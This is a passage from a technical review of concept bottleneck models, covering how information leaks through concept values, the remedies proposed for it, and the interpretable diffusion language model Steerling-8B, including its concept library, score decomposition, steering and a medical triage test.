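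Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept values can leak information even if $g$ never learns anything about the task. They trained $g$ on handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false. They then fixed $g$ and trained $f$ to predict from the two values whether a digit was odd or even. $f$ was right 69 percent of the time, although the true concepts would have allowed only 50 percent.

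A concept's probability carries extra information because it depends on how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the probability for "is a 4" hints at which digit the image shows. This value had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation in the images, and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86 percent accuracy. Even concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues defined by random boundaries leaked information, and leakage increased with the number of concepts.

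A high weight on a concept is poor evidence that the concept itself matters. In Mahinpei and colleagues' example, a network's value for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease were unrelated in the data.

### The step from image to concept

Margeloiu and colleagues also used heatmaps to see which parts of a photograph affected each concept. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the legs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that different concepts often had similar maps. A map that looks right for one concept can be misleading, because the network may have used the same region for several others.

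These maps are weaker evidence than the experiments with missing concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heatmap methods don't suit concept bottlenecks. The bird labels also weaken the evidence, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, even if a branch hid its legs. A network can match the leg-colour label of such a bird only by inferring the colour from the rest of the bird. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) makes this objection and argues for tests with labels that describe what is visible in each image.

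### Why training permits leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the concept loss. This loss ensures that each concept can be recovered from its value, but it doesn't stop the value from containing other information. In the worst case, one value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

The two striped species show how strongly training can favor leakage. Suppose both losses are the usual logarithmic ones. If the network output 0.95 for both species, the average concept loss would be 0.051. Lowering the value for B to 0.85 raises this to 0.107, an increase of 0.056. But $f$ can now distinguish the species, so the task loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, a decrease of 0.380. Leakage lowers the total loss even with $\lambda = 1$. With the 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, the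 decrease in task loss is almost 700 times the weighted increase in concept loss.

To remove the incentive, Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss that penalises differences between images with the same concept label. Their network, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value. It has a fixed target for each label, which for yes-or-no concepts is +3 for yes and −3 for no. If $z_j$ is the value before the noise, $t(c_j)$ the target and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty, the additional loss is

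$$\gamma \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_j - t(c_j)\big)^2$$

The logistic function converts values on this scale to probabilities, so the outputs 0.95 and 0.85 correspond to 2.94 and 1.73. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is 0.002 for species A and 0.80 for species B. The noise also makes the remaining difference between them hard to use.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by hiding some factors or attributes from the list of concepts. They then asked how much of the uncertainty about these the values removed, beyond what the concept labels already reveal. For four of their five datasets, this share and the accuracy on the final task were as follows, both in percent:

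| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Minimal, high $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | Leakage | 35.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| | Accuracy | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (drawn scenes) | Leakage | 45.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| | Accuracy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Leakage | 19.8 | 18.5 | 27.2 | 17.6 |
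| | Accuracy | 72.1 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 70.5 |
| Birds | Leakage | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| | Accuracy | 77.4 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 73.5 |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape, so nearly all of the concept bottleneck's success came from leakage. With high $\gamma$, accuracy fell to about the level of networks that use only yes-or-no concepts. But on CIFAR-10, the remedy removed very little of the leakage. The remedy hardly affected concept accuracy, which fell from 96.3 to 95.8 percent on birds.

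The measure can also miss leakage, because it covers only the hidden factors that the researchers chose. With a low $\gamma$ on Shapes3D, measured leakage was 2.5 percent, but the network still classified every shape correctly. The measure covered the colours of the floor and walls, but information about the shape must still have leaked.

Corrections were more reliable in minimal bottlenecks than in ordinary ones, which sometimes made more errors after a user corrected several concepts. Minimal bottlenecks with a low or medium $\gamma$ benefited the most from corrections, particularly when some concepts remained uncorrected.

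### Hard concepts and concept embeddings

A simpler remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to $f$. Rounded values are called hard concepts, and unrounded values are called soft concepts. In the example, rounding turns both 0.95 and 0.85 into 1, so the final layer can no longer separate the species. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the label. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, while hard concepts gave about 50 percent, as uninformative concepts should.

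Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* holds that they cannot, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than expected. Errors can cause such leakage. If a network wrongly answers yes to "is a 4" for some nines and for nothing else, a yes reveals that the digit is odd, even though the correct answer is always no. Rounding therefore limits how much each value can leak but doesn't rule out leakage.

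Concept embeddings do the opposite and let each concept carry more information. The network computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and $f$ receives a blend of the two, weighted by how likely the concept is. When a user corrects the concept, the network uses only the vector for the corrected value. Both vectors depend on the image, so the one for "striped" could differ between species A and B even after a correction. As the table shows, embeddings sometimes leaked more than an ordinary network.

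Other designs add unnamed units alongside the concepts to hold the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three independent concepts, each true half the time, where the label is yes if at least two are true. They gave the network labels for only two of the concepts and one unnamed unit for the third. The unnamed unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the other two. They also found leakage after concept whitening, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

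### How complete a set of concepts is

In the same experiment, a network with two concepts and no spare unit showed how strongly a missing concept invites leakage. If the two known concepts agree, they settle the label, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the third. The measure was the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, counting ties as half. With the true values of the two concepts, a tie occurs only if both cases are undecided, which happens a quarter of the time, so the best possible score is

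$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.875$$

The jointly trained network scored 0.999. It had stored information about the missing concept in its values for the other two.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of a network's predictive ability a set of concepts can account for. They call it completeness, but it is narrower than completeness in the sense of Gilpin and colleagues, because it concerns only whether the concepts are sufficient for the prediction. If $a_c$ is the best accuracy that anyone can reach from the concept scores alone, $a_f$ the accuracy of the full network and $a_r$ the accuracy of guessing, then

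$$\eta = \frac{a_c - a_r}{a_f - a_r}$$

Yeh and colleagues estimate $a_c$ by training a small network to turn the concept scores back into the full network's internal code, then passing that code through the full network's later layers to get a prediction. In Mahinpei and colleagues' example, two true concepts allow an accuracy of 75 percent, so if the full network is perfectly accurate, $\eta$ is $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$.

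Leaving out one concept can have a much larger effect. Suppose the label is yes when an odd number of ten independent concepts are true, and each is true half the time. Predicting the label from only nine of them is then no better than guessing. Yeh and colleagues use this case to show that an almost full list of concepts can have a score of 0.

A high score doesn't show that the names of the concepts account for the prediction, because leaked information also raises the score. For the two striped species, $\eta$ is 0 when calculated from the true concept and 1 when calculated from the values 0.95 and 0.85. A low score from true concepts means leakage is likely, because the concepts don't contain enough information for the task and training rewards the network for finding the rest elsewhere.

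### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a network without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. It therefore recommends controlling leakage rather than eliminating it. It considers leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the leaked part contains the information about the label that the concepts lack. Localisation means that the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes.

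For the two striped species, the network could output 1 for "striped" in both cases and use an unnamed unit to distinguish A from B. Correcting "striped" would then not erase the distinction. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the task error after replacing all the concept values with the true ones. This trains the network to perform well on corrected values while leaving the unnamed units available for other information.

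In the main test, the networks identified birds from only 22 of the 112 concepts. A network with 500 unnamed units and the additional loss was right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained bottleneck. Both networks predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky one with 500 unnamed units remained more accurate when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected concepts. This is the strongest result in the defence, because it shows that leakage doesn't necessarily make corrections useless. Without the additional loss, however, some leaky networks hardly responded to corrections.

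Espinosa Zarlenga calls most claims that leakage makes a network less interpretable "unfalsifiable", because they don't specify a measurable definition of interpretability. By the usual measures, the leaky network did well. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the leaky network with those in the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent bottlenecks with different random seeds (4.5). Without the additional loss, the average was only 2.0.

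This comparison leaves out the other 517 units. If five named concepts contributed 2 points each and 500 unnamed units contributed 0.1 each, the unnamed units would supply 50 of the 60 points, though none would appear on the list. The gain of almost 26 percentage points in accuracy suggests that the unnamed units matter a lot. Coverage, as defined in the first section, would quantify this by giving the share of a score that comes from named concepts. Anyone can measure that share, which answers the charge of unfalsifiability.

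Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete set of concepts, even a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining a prediction with explaining the correct answer. If a network uses only its 22 concepts, they fully determine its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. They can't explain why the bird belongs to its species, but they fully explain how the network got from the concepts to its prediction.

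### When some corrections do harm

A user of a network with hundreds of concepts will correct a few of them at most. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that the conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. Correcting concepts can increase the expected error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

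An invented example shows how this can happen. Species C is striped and species D is plain, and the value for "striped" is wrong in 10 percent of photographs. An unnamed unit is 1 in exactly those photographs, and the final layer reverses its decision whenever this unit is 1, so every prediction is right. If a user corrects a wrong value, the unnamed unit is still 1, and the final layer reverses a decision that is now correct. Correcting every wrong value therefore lowers accuracy from 100 to 90 percent. Both conditions hold here, because the unnamed unit alone carries no information about the species.

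Verghese and colleagues tested bird networks with 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average task loss rose above its starting value at any point. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but 91.2 percent of the orders were harmful.

They therefore added another loss, which penalises the network whenever correcting one more concept makes the prediction worse:

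$$\max\big(0,\ \ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the task loss for an image, and the training procedure samples different stages of correction. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4 percent. Accuracy stayed at about 78 percent, but the network predicted concepts slightly less well than one trained without either additional loss.

The share of harmful orders overstates the problem because even a tiny increase counts. The average of the largest increases was only 0.0054 before the remedy and 0.0004 after it. But these figures are averages over many photographs, so corrections could do much more harm in individual cases. Harm was greater when the chosen concepts left more of the task unexplained, which was also true in experiments with artificial data.

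### The case for training against leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the opposite view. They count leakage as unfaithfulness, because the explanation names a concept while the network uses something else. For each concept, they estimate how much information the predicted value carries about the final label, and how much the true concept carries. Concept-task leakage is the difference, as a share of the total uncertainty about the final label:

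$$\text{leakage} = \frac{I_{\text{value}} - I_{\text{concept}}}{H_{\text{label}}}$$

A negative result counts as zero. For the two striped species, the leakage is $(1 - 0)/1 = 1$, the highest possible value. A similar formula measures interconcept leakage.

Their network, f-CBM, uses the square of the same fraction as an additional loss. It also replaces the linear final layer with one that learns a curve for each concept and class and sums them, as in a generalized additive model. The reasoning is that if the final layer is too simple, training pushes the concept values to make up for what the layer can't express.

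Moreau and colleagues tested f-CBM on birds, news articles with photographs, and two collections of text. Early in training, the concept "athletic performance" had clearly different values for articles on food, music and technology, although it should be about equally irrelevant to all three. Later the three sets of values nearly merged. In a separate comparison on the news articles, the leakage loss cut concept-task leakage by 73 percent and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

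f-CBM lost more accuracy on birds. With 15 species and the smaller of two base networks, it was right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.3 percent for a network without a bottleneck and 66.2 percent for an independent bottleneck. With the larger base network, f-CBM leaked more on birds than the independent bottleneck did (0.045 against 0.025).

The measure has two weaknesses. It is calculated separately for each concept, so it would miss information that only a combination of values reveals. It also relies on the concept labels being correct. For the news articles, a program produced these labels by comparing each text and picture with the name of the concept. If the labels contain irrelevant information about the topic, a value that copies them counts as free of leakage.

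### What the two sides disagree about

Espinosa Zarlenga measures accuracy, concept prediction, the effect of correcting concepts and the largest weights. Moreau and colleagues also test corrections, and they measure how much more the concept values reveal than the concept labels do. On the news articles, f-CBM was the only network that consistently improved as they corrected more concepts, and a leakier competitor got worse. This is compatible with Espinosa Zarlenga's results because Moreau and colleagues did not test a leaky network trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss.

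Researchers disagree about whether an explanation may leave part of a prediction unexplained. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers a partial explanation of an accurate network to a full explanation of an inaccurate one. Moreau and colleagues want the concepts to be the actual basis of the prediction.

Where the leaked information is stored matters more than either side's position suggests. If it has its own unnamed units, the explanation can show how much of the score they supply, and the concept names can still be accurate. If it is hidden in the value for "striped", the explanation attributes part of the score to stripes when that part comes from unrelated information. This second case is a problem of interpretation, which is harder for a user to notice than the problem of coverage in the first.

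### Concepts added after training

Few datasets come with concept labels, so many researchers add a bottleneck to an already trained network. This post-hoc bottleneck leaves the original network unchanged. The only new parts to train are a simple map from the network's internal code to concept values and a final layer that follows it. The concept labels come from another dataset or from a model that compares images with text.

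Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that these bottlenecks were only slightly more accurate than ones with the same number of random, meaningless concepts. A small invented case shows why random concepts work. Suppose the original code has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the "concepts" are

$$v_1 = 2a + b, \qquad v_2 = a - b$$

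Since $a = (v_1 + v_2)/3$ and $b = v_1 - 2a$, the new final layer can recover the original code and classify as well as before, no matter what $v_1$ and $v_2$ are called. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean anything.

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful if its concept values match the true concepts as closely as possible on the images it will be used for. This corresponds to the condition of interpretation in the first section. A bottleneck can be unfaithful without leaking. Suppose a detector learned "striped" from pictures of fabric and outputs 0.1 for every bird. This constant value carries no information about the species, so nothing leaks, but the explanation "not striped" is false for every striped bird.

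To find such failures, they used drawings of single objects in 36 combinations of shape, colour and texture. They compared the learned final layer with a fixed rule that would classify every object correctly if it received the true concepts:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with learned final layer | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of drawings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
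| True labels, very different pictures | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Labels from the object detector Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned final layer classified every object correctly in all four cases, so its accuracy did not reveal the concept errors. Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so a detector that usually marks concepts as absent still gets a fairly high concept accuracy, but the fixed rule relies on detecting the ones that are present.

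Random errors did little damage because they tend to cancel out during training, but systematic errors don't. For example, if a labelling model labels a boat wherever it detects water, the bottleneck learns to do the same. Checking for such errors requires true concept labels for at least some images.

Detecting a mismatch between datasets is easier. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from the images used in the task. The better it separated them, the more errors the concept values contained, with a correlation above 0.9. This test needs no concept labels for the task, so a hospital could use it to check whether concepts learned from one scanner's images are likely to be reliable on another's.

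## Language models that route predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck for birds or knee X-rays can use a short list of concepts because its task is narrow. A language model has to continue recipes, court judgments and Python programs, and nobody can list in advance every concept that might affect the next word. If the list is too short, the model either predicts badly or, like some of the bird networks, encodes the missing information in the values of the listed concepts.

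One answer is to add unnamed features that the network learns, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird networks, with a training penalty that discourages them from encoding the same thing as the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues trace this design to concept bottleneck generative models from 2024. A version for proteins followed in 2025. That year, Chung-En Sun and others also built concept bottlenecks into large language models, using ChatGPT to generate concepts for particular datasets, such as world, sport, business and technology for a news dataset. Backpack language models, from 2023, instead gave each word several learned "sense vectors" without names.

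Steerling-8B, an 8.4-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, applies the idea to general text. The company released it in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls the model the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, each represented by a mask token, and first fills in the blank where its prediction has the highest confidence. During training, it learns to restore text in which some tokens are masked.

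### Turning documents into 33,732 concepts

The model needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of training text, so Madsen and colleagues automated the work:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a paragraph or so long. An existing language model gave each chunk about 10 to 15 free-form tags, such as "fishing techniques".
2. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones.
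3. The language model named and described the remaining clusters, and they merged near-duplicates.
4. They trained a smaller network, the annotator, to assign the concepts to any text, and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of training text.

The final list has 33,732 entries. Most describe content, and the other 126 cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics related to AI alignment.

A language model rated how well the labels fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the connection is weak or superficial and 3 means the concept is moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the annotator's labels for new text averaged 2.94. People gave ratings about 0.4 points higher on a small sample. Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels, so even if it had learned them perfectly, it would often activate a concept for text that is only loosely related to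 that concept.

### An exact sum for every score

Like most language models, Steerling-8B is built around a transformer, a stack of layers (32 here) in which each position in the text can use information from other positions. For each position, the transformer produces a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes $h$ directly to its output layer, which scores each token $y$ in the vocabulary by multiplying $h$ by that token's weights $W_y$.

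In Steerling-8B, a concept module sits between the two. It computes an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for every named concept and an activation $u_j$ for each of 101,196 unnamed features. Every concept and feature also has a learned direction, $K_i$ or $U_j$, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The module then writes the hidden state as

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

where the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the first two sums leave over. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits in the same way:

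$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

The finished model includes at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed features in the sum for each position, so the list is short enough to inspect.

An invented example with two numbers instead of 4,096 shows how this works. The hidden state is (3, 1), and the token "oven" has the weights (1, 2). The concept "baking" has an activation of 0.8 and the direction (2, 0), so it supplies (1.6, 0). Unnamed features supply (1, 0.5), which leaves a residual of (0.4, 0.5). The contributions to the score for "oven" are

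$$1.6 + 2.0 + 1.4 = 5.0$$

The output layer would get the same score directly from the hidden state, since $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$. As with DUNE's subunits, the parts adding up exactly is not evidence that they mean anything. If "baking" had the meaningless direction (−5, 7), it would contribute 7.2 and the residual would contribute −4.2, but the total would still be 5.

The residual also affects what an intervention does. Switching "baking" off should lower the score by 1.6, and it does if the residual keeps its old value. If the module recalculated the residual from its definition, the residual would increase by 1.6 and the score would not change. The explanation therefore predicts the effect of an edit exactly, but only if the rest of the sum stays fixed.

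*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design with a stricter bottleneck. It had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the named and unnamed features. Madsen and colleagues compared the two versions in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, accuracy levelled off at about 31 percent without the residual and 36 percent with it, where guessing would score 25 percent. They kept the residual but randomly disabled part of it during training to keep the model from depending on it too much.

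In an online discussion of *Steerling-8B*, one sceptical reader objected that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts causing its decisions. Each concept's term is part of the sum that gives the score, so the objection doesn't apply to that step. It has more force one step earlier, because the hidden state already fixes every score before the module works out which concepts to divide that state into. How the transformer arrives at the hidden state is as opaque as in any other language model, and the concept module holds only about 4 percent of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues call the model inherently interpretable, but only for specified questions about its output, and they write that "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

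### Keeping the names attached

The training labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that the concept is active at least once among the chunk's masked tokens. If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this probability is

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.928$$

Another loss trains the unnamed features to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts don't capture. A third, the independence loss, penalises the model when the named and unnamed parts of the hidden state vary together across tokens, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, if the named part takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the unnamed part is always its square, their covariance and the penalty are both zero, even though the unnamed part depends entirely on the named part. Madsen and colleagues chose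 a linear measure because the scores are linear sums.

None of this prevents leakage into the named concepts. To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's own activations with the labels early in training, then gradually did so less. When they stopped the replacements completely before the end of a small model's initial training, the model predicted text just as well, but its concepts matched their names less closely, scoring about 2.6 instead of 3.7 out of 5. They also stopped the replacements completely in Steerling-8B's later training, although its score for this match held steady. They did not measure leakage directly, for instance by checking how much more the activations reveal than the labels do.

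### Tracing an output to the prompt

A researcher can test which words in a prompt mattered by removing one and measuring how the score changes. An ordinary language model isn't trained on inputs with gaps, so the change may be meaningless. Steerling-8B was trained on masked text, so it has a trained token that represents a missing word.

Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, which moves a word's internal code in small steps from the mask's code to the word's own code and adds up how the score responds. The model seems to have been trained only on the two ends of this path, although they say it was trained on the states along it. During training, each position held either a whole token or a mask, never a mixture such as 40 percent word and 60 percent mask. Simply masking the word and rerunning the model would avoid this problem.

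Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues point out that this resemblance doesn't show that the passages influenced the output. They add that the similarity is guaranteed to reflect the model's own representation if the same encoder is used for both retrieval and prediction. In Steerling-8B, however, the annotator produced the codes for the training passages, and another network translates the model's hidden states into those codes.

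### Steering by editing a concept

To steer the model towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add the concept's direction to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. They set the strength so that the largest direct effect on any token's score is the same for all concepts. If one unit of a direction raises the score of the token it affects most by 0.5 points, and the target effect is 10 points, the strength is 20.

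Suppressing a concept is harder, because subtracting its direction also raises the scores of tokens that the concept normally lowers. When the concept was "academic and commercial publishing", plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The final method therefore pushes the hidden state away from the concept and also lowers token scores, but only for tokens whose scores the concept normally raises.

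Adding a direction in an earlier layer is a different intervention from changing a term in the final sum. The change passes through the remaining layers of the transformer, so the concept contributions cannot predict the result exactly. At first it often failed, and some rarer concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues then added four short training phases that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for writing words typical of it. A language model judged the results for 72 random concepts, rating from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared and how good the text was:

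| Method | Concept | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, first checkpoint | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named in the prompt, first checkpoint | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, first checkpoint | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The further training also included 150 billion tokens of general text, but a smaller experiment suggests that the steering phases themselves helped, raising the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19. After this training, steering still did no better overall than naming the concept in the first checkpoint's prompt. It expressed the concept more strongly but made the text less fluent.

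### How much of a score has a name

The sum includes every contribution, but a reader can understand only the named ones. Their share of the score depends on whether positive and negative contributions cancel or are counted by absolute size. Suppose named concepts contribute +3 and −2 to a token's score and the unnamed part contributes +1. The net score is 2, of which the named concepts supply 1, or 50 percent. By absolute size, they supply 5 of 6 points, or 83 percent.

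Madsen and colleagues use absolute values, but they take them after adding up each channel, and they count the unnamed features together with the named concepts:

$$\frac{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}| + |\text{unnamed}| + |\text{residual}|}$$

In the example, the named total is +1. This measure gives 100 percent if the other +1 comes from unnamed features and 50 percent if it comes from the residual.

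By this definition, the concept module accounts for 87.6 percent of the scores in the base model and 89.3 percent after training to follow instructions. The residual supplies the rest. Madsen and colleagues do not report a separate share for the named concepts. This is a serious omission, because a user can read only contributions that have names, and the unnamed features outnumber the named concepts three to one. Some unnamed features are understandable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes features for British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode characters. But researchers have to work out these meanings after training, as they would for the units of an ordinary network.

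The measure can also overstate how much the concepts matter to the choice of a token, because a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose the candidate tokens are "7" and "8". The concept "arithmetic" adds 10 points to both, while the residual adds 2 points to "7" and nothing to "8". The concept supplies 83 percent of the score for "7", but only the residual makes "7" more likely than "8". Topic concepts may often behave like this, since a topic makes many words more likely at once. Measuring how much the concepts and the residual each contribute to the difference between the two highest scores would reveal the overstatement.

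A more direct test is to remove the residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that doing so had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the finished model depends little on its residual, but it doesn't separate the effect of the named concepts from that of the unnamed features either.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

Because a language model had named the concepts, Madsen and colleagues tested whether people would recognise them. They sampled 100 concepts from across the library and, for each one, listed the words most characteristic of text with that label. For example, a word that makes up 2 percent of that text and 0.1 percent of all text is 20 times as common there as it is overall.

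In the first phase, nine people saw only these word lists. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. Of their 303 ratings, 55 percent were 4 or 5 and 17 percent were 1 or 2. The raters agreed moderately (intraclass correlation 0.43), so differences between the concepts accounted for a little under half of the variation in the ratings.

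In the second phase, eight people rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The library's own names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other participants had written averaged 3.50. Names of other concepts with similar wording scored 2.72, and names from a neighbouring subject area scored 2.08, so the participants were not simply approving any plausible name.

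This is good evidence that many of the names fit the text they came from. But 34 concepts are only about 0.1 percent of the library, and the word lists came from labelled training text, not from Steerling-8B. To check the model itself, Madsen and colleagues had a language model compare each concept's name with the tokens that its direction boosts most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means many tokens are off-topic and 4 means most fit. Nobody in the human study used the model's explanations to predict what it would write. That would have tested the explanations' completeness, as the slider task did for generative networks.

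### What the concept module costs

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a "fixed tax", a small penalty that doesn't grow with the model. To test this further, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they trained several model sizes at each of four compute budgets (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). The budgets run from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of about 50, although Madsen and colleagues describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B itself used far more, $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

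They conclude that the module shifts the scaling curves by a small, fixed amount, but the fitted curves also differ in slope. Ten times as much compute lowered the loss of left-to-right models by 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11 and 15 percent. If these trends continued, the module would eventually make models better. Madsen and colleagues give a more plausible explanation, which is that the fixed list of concepts takes up 89 percent of all parameters in the smallest models, so these models do unusually badly and make the curves look too steep.

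This distortion makes the small models a poor guide to how much the module raises the loss at 8 billion parameters. One of the fitted curves predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This shows that the loss of a model with the module is predictable, but not how much lower it would have been without the module. Measuring that difference would require a second Steerling-8B without the module, but at this size the comparisons are with other developers' models.

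Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, about 11 percent below the 57.8 percent average of six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It did slightly better than Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3). The gap widened after training to follow instructions. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on a partly different set of six benchmarks, about a quarter less than the 45.4 percent average of five peers. The lower compute, the training data and the module could each explain part of the gap. The peers date from 2023 to 2025, so they are also well behind current models.

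The measures of interpretability improved with compute in both families that had the module. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues compared them with predictions from the small models' compute:

| Measure | Better if | Predicted | Steerling-8B | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
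| Share from the concept module | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between names and favoured tokens (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The overlap was better than the first set of curves predicted but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a second set, which considers model size and amount of text separately. The second set described the small models more accurately. The overlap also rose sharply late in the initial training and again after instruction training, so more compute doesn't reliably keep the two parts separate if the training procedure changes. Madsen and colleagues found that increasing model size mainly improved concept detection and the separation of the two parts, while adding training text mainly improved the match with the names. No single way of dividing a compute budget between model size and text is therefore best for every measure.

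The low concept loss is only weak evidence that the model identifies concepts well, because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If ten were present, a model that gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0027. Guide Labs also reports a more informative result, that a randomly chosen present concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one 96.2 percent of the time.

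### An outside test in medical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing concepts could correct the model's mistakes. They asked Steerling-8B to assess descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent attention. Among 132 hazardous cases that a physician had written, the model recognised 47 and missed 85. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard, replaced their activations with fixed values and ran the model again:

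| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from correct cases | 19 | 24 |
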